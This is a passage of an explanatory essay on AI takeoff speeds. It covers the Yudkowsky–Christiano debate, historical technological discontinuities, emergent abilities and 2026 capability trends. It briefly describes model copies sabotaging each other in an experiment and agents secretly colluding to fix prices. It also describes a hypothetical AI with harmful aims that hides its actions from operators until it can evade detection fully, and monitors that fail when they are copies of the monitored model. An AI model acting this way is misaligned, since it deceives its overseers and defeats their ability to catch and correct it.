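Some critics of CAIS go further and expect copies to act as a single agent, because they share the same values and have no reason to form rival factions. But copies of one model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment, which is evidence against this as a general rule. The prediction may become more accurate as models improve, because copies of the most capable models usually made peace.

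### Systems that advise and systems that act

Buyers may also prefer one system that acts to many that only advise. If an AI takes one minute to do each step of a project and a person takes nine minutes to approve each one, letting the AI act without approval makes the work ten times as fast. A company will find it hard to keep checking every step once its competitors have stopped.

Drexler answers that people can set goals and monitor results without approving every step. He also expects competition to give companies little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI. This seems plausible for research, where a delay of a day rarely matters, but less convincing for defence against cyberattacks, where the attacker's AI may act within seconds.

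Developers now sell agents that work on software for long periods without supervision, so buyers do want systems that act. This doesn't refute CAIS, which treats agents as one kind of service. Companies letting AI choose their goals would be a much stronger challenge to Drexler's view.

### When a network acts as one system

A single general model can explore several solutions at once, as Gemini Deep Think does before combining them into an answer. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues think a large group of agents, such as a fully automated corporation, could have goals and a worldview different from its members'. A customer might not know whether such a company ran on one model or a thousand, and its effect on jobs or science could be the same either way.

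A network that can do nearly everything is capable and general, so it counts as a strong AI. The number of parts is then a poor guide to how much the network will change society, but it still affects who controls the network, whether people can inspect it and how it fails.

Under CAIS, control could rest with one company that owns every service or be divided among thousands that own one each. Divided ownership makes it harder for anyone to use the whole network to seize power, but also makes the network harder to stop. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent to have a verified legal owner. They also want authorised people to be able to interrupt an agent and any work it has passed to other agents.

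They suggest that a network may be easier to inspect than a single model, because people can record the messages between agents but can't easily read what happens inside a model. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a transcript of agents debating can serve as an explanation of their decision. But each agent is still opaque, and a large network may produce far more messages than anyone can read. When thousands of agents contribute to a mistake, it can also be hard to tell which one is responsible.

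A network can fail in ways that a single system can't, for instance if agents secretly cooperate to fix prices or one agent's error spreads to the rest. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. If each layer missed a tenth of dangerous actions and the misses were independent, one in 10,000 would get past all four, but if every layer missed the same actions, one in ten would. The layers could miss the same actions if the agents and the systems that monitor them were all copies of the same model.

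## Why might AI capability jump instead of rising steadily?

Even if no number of weak AIs can replace a strong one, the arrival of a single system can be a turning point only if capability jumps or rises too fast for people to adapt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a jump in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, as industrial machinery did. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later argued for gradual progress and debated Yudkowsky online in 2021. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) is a good guide to their dispute. Their views are closer than they sound, since Christiano gave a sudden "takeoff" about a one-in-three chance.

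AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments for a jump. It finds none that convincingly shows AI is much more likely to jump than other technologies, which rarely do, but it leaves the question open.

### Humans and other apes

Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build power stations. Alexander notes that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the rest of the world, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spacecraft.

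Replying to a 2018 essay by Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so the change that turned an ape's brain into a human one must have been fairly small (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yet it brought ability in a huge number of fields at once. A brain that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals could also design a nuclear reactor. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. If one small addition can make a mind so much more general, AI developers might stumble on a similar one.

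Alexander estimates how sudden a jump could be by comparing AI's history with evolution. Going from chimpanzee level to human level took seven million years, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared. If AI made the same advance in 1.4% of its roughly 70-year history, it would take about one year. He calls the comparison very forced.

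Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. A chimpanzee slightly better at physics would not have had more offspring than other chimpanzees, so evolution left easy improvements unused until they happened to become valuable. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales leap once it sets one up, but only because the managers had neglected something obvious for years. AI companies always care about usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements early.

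AI Impacts also doubts that humans are so far ahead of other apes at what evolution did select for, roughly the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. Human success may owe more to groups and language than to individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people thrive mainly by learning what earlier generations worked out. When the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861, they ate a local plant without preparing it as the Aboriginal people there did. Both men died, although Aboriginal people with the same kind of brain had lived in the region for thousands of years.

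If Henrich is right, the leap came when apes began to accumulate knowledge. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of that knowledge and can't gain it a second time. But AI systems that passed everything they learned to each other might begin a faster kind of accumulation. Henrich's explanation therefore allows for another leap, but suggests that it could come from many connected systems instead of one very clever one.

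Yudkowsky's best reply is that humans show a leap in capability is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's explanation gives a reason to expect smoother progress from AI, but it can't rule out a similar leap. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply in detail, yet Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff and called the arguments speculative. His caution seems about right, since the argument from human evolution rests on one species.

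### A single missing idea

General intelligence might depend on a few simple ideas, and a system might need all of them to work. Researchers could then find nearly all of them with little visible progress, and capability would jump when somebody found the last one. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is the Wright brothers' aeroplane, whose prototypes were not just slower versions of it.

AI Impacts lists a few reasons people give for thinking intelligence might be simple, such as that evolution found it fairly quickly, or that the kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be enough for many other intellectual tasks. Some people suspect that deep learning, which today's models are built on, is already a general method for producing intelligence. If so, the case for a jump is weaker, because the remaining progress would come from more hardware and many adjustments, which usually bring steady gains.

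Christiano accepts that a single trick often turns a failing project into a working one. He doesn't expect this to happen to the best system in the world, because its developers will already have used the easy tricks. An idea can also be essential without causing a jump, because new ideas often start out only a little better than the mature methods they replace. The transformer, the design behind most language models, may be an example. Yudkowsky cites it as a key insight, but when he and Christiano resumed their debate in November 2021, Christiano said he doubted that its invention was very visible on a graph of translation quality over time.

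Hanson objects more generally that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a single discovery seldom brings a large share of the total gain. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and he sees little reason for AI to be different.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes jumps in AI capability from the lumpiness of tasks, the subject of Drexler's work on AI services. A set of tasks is lumpy if one system can do all of it much more efficiently than several systems that divide it up. Hanson compares this with the size of firms. Marx expected each industry to end up with a monopolist, but most scholars today think there are limits to how large firms can grow. A firm tends to make for itself whatever needs close coordination and buy the rest. Hanson expects AI systems to have similar limits, and thinks Drexler's critics ignore what businesses and software developers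 have learned about building very large things.

One of those critics, Rohin Shah, expected that once developers could build a single agent trained as a whole, it would outperform a collection of services at most tasks. General models have since taken over a lot of specialist work, including olympiad mathematics, which favours Shah's view. Yudkowsky counts the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a defeat for Hanson.

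A model can become very general through thousands of small improvements, so its breadth doesn't show that any one discovery was large. Its breadth is better evidence that tasks are lumpy, meaning that one system can learn to do many of them. Lumpy tasks help explain why a collection of specialists might not match a strong AI, but for capability to jump, innovation has to be lumpy too, with a single discovery producing a large gain.

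### Uneven skills

An AI can't replace a person at a job until its weakest essential skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may be far better than the person's. Suppose driving takes three skills, a human driver scores 100 on each, and an AI improves by 20 points a year on each.

| Skill | AI's score now | AI's score in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what other drivers will do | 40 | 100 |
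| Steering | 80 | 140 |
| Noticing cyclists | 100 | 160 |

Suppose an AI can't drive alone for three years because it lacks one necessary skill. Its ability to notice cyclists improves steadily during that time, reaching 160 on a scale where human drivers score 100. When the AI finally replaces those drivers, the skill with which cars notice cyclists jumps from 100 to 160, even though the AI improved at a constant rate. A general AI could cause similar jumps across the whole economy if it is already superhuman at most tasks by the time it becomes adequate at the last necessary one.

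But people can use some of an AI's skills before it has the last one. A carmaker could add the AI's cyclist detector to ordinary cars a year from now, when it scores 120, and the improvement would reach the roads in stages. AI Impacts points out that drivers already let computers navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. New processes also replace old ones constantly, so if uneven skills usually caused large jumps, history would contain many of them.

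AI Impacts concedes that this reply doesn't work for every skill. If a computer can drive very fast but not safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human driver's judgement. Similarly, in the ten-task job, the machines' speed helps little while a person still does the tenth task.

Christiano expects the human contribution to shrink gradually, so people will be adding very little by the time AI replaces them. If the share of a job that needs a person falls from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%, the largest possible speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 and then 1,000. Over ten years that would be rapid growth, but within a month it would feel like a jump. Yudkowsky answers that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses. No vehicle was powered partly by an engine and partly by a horse, but cars and horses did share the streets for decades.

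### A million copies at once

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run, the same hardware can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. If each copy does the work of a skilled engineer, the developer gains the equivalent of 10,000 engineers at once.

AI Impacts considers this argument confused. Nearly every product takes much more effort to make the first time than to make again, and software is the extreme case. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without upheaval, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

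Replacing every copy of an old model with a new one raises total output by the same proportion as replacing a single copy. If *N* copies of the old model each do *a* units of work and *N* copies of the new one each do *b*, total output rises from *Na* to *Nb*, a ratio of *b*/*a* whatever the number of copies. If the old model did 90 units a day and the new one does 100, output rises by 11%, whether there is one copy or 10,000. If the old model did only one unit a day, output rises a hundredfold, but only because each copy of the new model does a hundred times as much work.

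Copying a model can't create a jump in capability, but it can make a jump affect society sooner. If engineers invented a vastly better power station tomorrow, countries would need decades to build enough of them, so the effect would be gradual. A vastly better model could replace its predecessor within days wherever the hardware already existed.

Yudkowsky adds that besides copying a working general intelligence, developers can give it 100 times as much computing power, which evolution could not do for an ape. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using as much as they could get. Hardware would cause a jump only if something else, such as a new algorithm, suddenly made it more valuable. Extra hardware, like copying, therefore enlarges a jump that has some other cause.

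### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano's general argument for gradual progress is that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it usually comes first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would itself transform the world. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train a weaker one that could still transform the world, and collecting enormous profits in the meantime.

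Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a claim he and Yudkowsky debate at length. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. If he is right, weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time the strongest AI arrived, so its arrival would matter less.

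Gradual progress can still be fast. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

Yudkowsky agrees that a weaker version of a technology will nearly always come first, but he doesn't think it will be worth much. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Obstacles outside the technology can make the weaker version even less useful. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps, because approval takes far longer than design. An AI that can drive won't affect transport until governments allow it on the road. He therefore thinks economic growth could stay near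 its usual rate until an AI is powerful enough to bypass such obstacles.

He also gives the example of an AI with harmful aims. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would have good reason to do nothing, since its operators would probably catch it. Once it could hide everything, it might act at once, so a small gain in ability would cause a very large change in behaviour.

AI Impacts argues that thresholds in general tend not to cause jumps in value for money, because people spend more to cross them. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would have to pay for it, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money.

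A steady trend helps people predict when an AI will become useful for a task only if they know what level the task requires, and AI developers often don't. Alexander quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on this measure, but no one could tell from the trend how low perplexity had to fall before a model would be useful for a given task. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

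Companies might also put their money into specialised robots and neglect general AI until very late. Yudkowsky gives an analogy in his November exchange with Christiano. For most of history humans were slower than cheetahs, so an investor who wanted speed would have paid for better muscles and tendons. By the time people could build cars, they already dominated the planet.

Christiano answers that an AI can attract investment without being a good robot, as long as it helps engineers design better robots. He expects AI that speeds up research in this way to appear years before any AI that could take over the world. This is probably the strongest reply to the cheetah example, because no ape could have helped evolution design a faster cat. The reply depends on whether partial help with research is valuable, and on how AI that improves AI behaves once it starts to work.

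### What the two views predict

The debate is hard to settle because, as Alexander puts it, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and these look the same until the end. The 2021 conversations did bring out some differences:

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Probably stays near its usual growth until the end |
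| Investment in AI | Reaches trillions of dollars before the most powerful systems exist | Very unlikely to reach that level, since regulation limits what AI can earn |
| Coding assistants | Start out almost useless and improve smoothly | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two |
| Origin of the decisive system | A heavily funded, mainstream kind of AI | Possibly a prototype from a neglected line of research |

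World output has not yet doubled in four years or in one, so the main prediction remains untested. The rapid growth in spending on AI hardware fits Christiano's view. Coding assistants have plainly not stagnated, but Yudkowsky's forecast was so broad that almost any result would have fitted it, so he earns little credit. Christiano complained at the time that people need to make predictions before they can claim that events proved them right.

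One test came almost immediately, in November 2021, when Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky at first estimated the efficiency gain at between tenfold and a hundredfold, which he thought would refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI.

But MuZero had also reached what looked like a higher level of play. Branwen estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind published similar results soon afterwards, which suggested that a small outside group had not pulled far ahead of it. Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had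 won "a Bayes point", meaning the evidence should move people slightly towards Christiano's view.

### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

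The stakes were deliberately small. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, which is one "bit" of evidence. Without a gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano then suggested that even these updates might be too large, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

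Yudkowsky won, because Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five problems in 2025, just enough for gold. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement, according to a comment under his original post. But Yudkowsky had also put the chance of gold below 50%, so the result came sooner than either of them expected.

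The models' gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad may not have been a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Both models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25, and neither solved the sixth, which was rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's model solved one rated 30 from an American contest that spring, and AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed no new ability but did show better reliability, since the models could submit only one answer to each problem.

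Christiano had said in advance that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. But he also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put their effort than on slow, smooth improvement in the models.

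The contest is also relevant to another of his predictions, that AI would move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. No model did well at first on the March 2025 American olympiad. By the 2026 international contest, several companies' models were getting full marks. The models moved quickly through the range of talented teenagers, though in several steps.

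## How often have technologies, and AI itself, jumped before?

Comparisons with apes and aeroplanes can show that a jump in AI is possible, but they give little idea of how likely one is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) searched history for technologies that had suddenly advanced far beyond their past trend.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth more. It calls one "robust" if it judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point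 to fall plainly outside it.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was one of the largest jumps. Until then, the fastest way to get a message from New York to London was by ship. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Those figures imply a crossing of about nine and a half days. AI Impacts based its measure on a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, which the cable could send in about four hours, 56 times as fast as a ship.

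To turn this into years, we need to know how quickly ships had been improving. If they had been gaining 2.5% of their 1858 speed every year, a gain of 55 times that speed would equal 55/0.025, or 2,200 years of progress. AI Impacts, working from historical records, gets 2,085. But if the 2.5% had compounded like interest, ships would have become 56 times as fast in only about 160 years. So the size of a discontinuity depends heavily on which curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the steeper curve that seems to fit warships of the period best.

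### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends (37 by the count at the start of Grace's post). In 20 of them, it found a total of 88 sudden jumps, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, but most were in trends too noisy or too short to be sure about. Only ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century.

| Event | What jumped | Years gained at once |
|---|---|---|
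| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
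| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one of these jumps. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. The trends also cover very different lengths of time, some of them thousands of years, so the figure should not be read as AI's chance of a large jump. Per year, the average trend had only a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump, or about 1% per decade. That rate may be too low, because it counts long stretches of ancient history with hardly any data. The ten events are also not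 independent, since four of them come from three closely related measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic.

Jumps were also much more common in the study's 16 "product features", such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. A feature can jump because designers sacrifice everything else for it. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they were small and could only be aimed at something as large as a city. The ship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons jumped some 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight, but Grace found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. Penicillin, by contrast, transformed medicine without causing a discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling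 fast.

So a jump on some measure of AI would not have to matter much, and AI could matter enormously without one.

### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Some of the ten jumps came from steady progress. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean, so it did not affect the speed record for crossing one. Planes improved for 16 years before their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so those years of improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

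The intercontinental missile is an even purer case of a jump. An unpowered object needs a certain minimum speed to cross an ocean, and that speed was far higher than any plane could fly. Grace thinks someone who followed rocket progress could plausibly have predicted the jump.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After ceramic superconductors appeared, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace describes the connection as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow.

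### Chess, Go and proteins

The AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend, and progress was so regular that a point four years ahead, in 2008, stands out on the graph. Chess programs had been improving steadily when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though most people remember that win as a sudden event. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the deep learning boom, was also less than ten years ahead of trend at labelling images, although the earlier trend covered only two years.

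AI Impacts did not include Go or protein structure prediction, which are better candidates for a jump. In 2016 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. From 2006 to 2016, the best entries in the biennial contest for predicting protein structures scored no more than about 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020.

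If the trend before AlphaFold was flat, its jump equaled infinitely many years of earlier progress, because progress at a rate of zero would never have reached the same result. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress works worst when the earlier series is short and nearly flat, as it was here. Even so, AlphaFold probably comes closer to a real discontinuity than anything else in AI's history before 2026, and it was a narrow system.

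### Fifty steps in a row

A long job can hide a threshold for the same reason that a project with many handovers between agents can: every step has to succeed. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability

*p*^*n*

A model that gets each step of a 50-step job right 90% of the time finishes the job only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. This would look like a small improvement in a test of single steps, but it would make a useless model useful to someone who needs the whole job done.

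Nothing about this requires a sudden advance. In the next table, the share of steps that go wrong simply halves every year.

| Year | Steps that go wrong | 10-step job succeeds | 50-step job succeeds | 500-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 94% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 97% | 86% | 21% |
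| 6 | 0.16% | 98% | 92% | 46% |

If a company's jobs each had 500 steps, models would finish almost none of them for four years, then nearly half of them two years later. The length, in steps, of the longest job that a model finishes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

In real work, a good agent notices and fixes some of its mistakes, so long jobs are easier than the formula implies. Some jobs also have one step that is much harder than the rest, which makes average reliability irrelevant. Even so, progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another, and both measures can be accurate.

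### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models' abilities jump as the models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of short sums, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

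Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. The usual arithmetic test gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right 6% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get the whole answer right 66% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

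Schaeffer's argument explains many of the jumps, though probably not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tests until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. Even the jumps that Schaeffer's argument does explain matter to people who rely on the answers, because a bridge designer can't use a sum with one wrong digit.

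So far, people have been poor at predicting when an AI ability will appear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relates its models' abilities to their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Models below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

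These differences are smaller than they sound. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a 37% probability. That probability rises to 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76, the loss at which OpenAI's models began to solve famous open problems.

### The 2026 bend in the loss curve

The same post includes loss figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year.

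This is a sharp change in the rate of progress, like the one that followed the ceramic superconductors, but it falls short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. In nine months at the new rate, loss falls by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend by November. That is less than half the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, and it came from a series of models instead of one. If the new rate continues, loss will be ten years ahead of the old trend by about October 2027, but by then it would make more sense to compare it with the new trend.

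The old rate was also unusually slow. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then benefited from two years of delayed research all at once. If so, part of the factor of seven is catching up, and the bend would look gentler against a fairer baseline. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

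The measurement is also in some doubt. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which thezvi doubts but considers possible because OpenAI's sample of text is small. A more basic problem is that loss can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Nobody knows how low it can go, so it is unclear how large an advance the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was. If the floor is 0.6, the fall removed about half of the error that a model could remove, but if the floor is 0.3, it removed about a quarter.

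### Capability indices

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this objection in a post that publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives some of the figures:

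| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with practically the same loss are 22 points apart, and GPT-4.5 is less capable than two models with a worse loss.

The index in the table is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into a single score. On Epoch AI's index, the record rose about 6 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. Since then it has risen 14 points a year in a nearly straight line.

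One model, o1, scored clearly above the earlier trend. It scored about 143 when it came out in December 2024, while the line for older models had reached 134 and Epoch AI's expected range for the next such model ended at 139. That put o1 about 1.3 years ahead. Every record-setting model since has stayed within the range around the new line, but this is a weak test because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models. Reassuringly, a later model also fits. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which the line had projected for late September 2026.

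So on this index 2026 looks like a continuation of earlier years, even though OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply in February. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the two measures may diverge because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the additional text they write while working on an answer.

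The faster pace also varies between measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures in April and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It found a one-off jump on these when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. The three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

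METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress at a single company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The data on Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but adding the unreleased models makes the change look like a lasting acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and prefers a third reading, in which a jump at Mythos is followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

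In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, ongoing), nostalgebraist argues that the best AI models are not improving four times as fast as they were before the 2024 and 2025 accelerations, because each acceleration happened at a different company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

### How large would a discontinuity in AI have to be?

AI Impacts' definition is very demanding for a technology that already improves this fast. To be ten years ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index, a model would have to score 140 points above the trend, almost four times the gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

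METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is an even starker example. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists estimates from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Ten years at that rate is 30 doublings, so a moderate discontinuity would mean a model that handles tasks about a billion times as long as its predecessor could.

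Measurement error could hide a smaller jump. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, which covers nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single point on it, which makes jumps hard to identify because they show up as differences between individual points.

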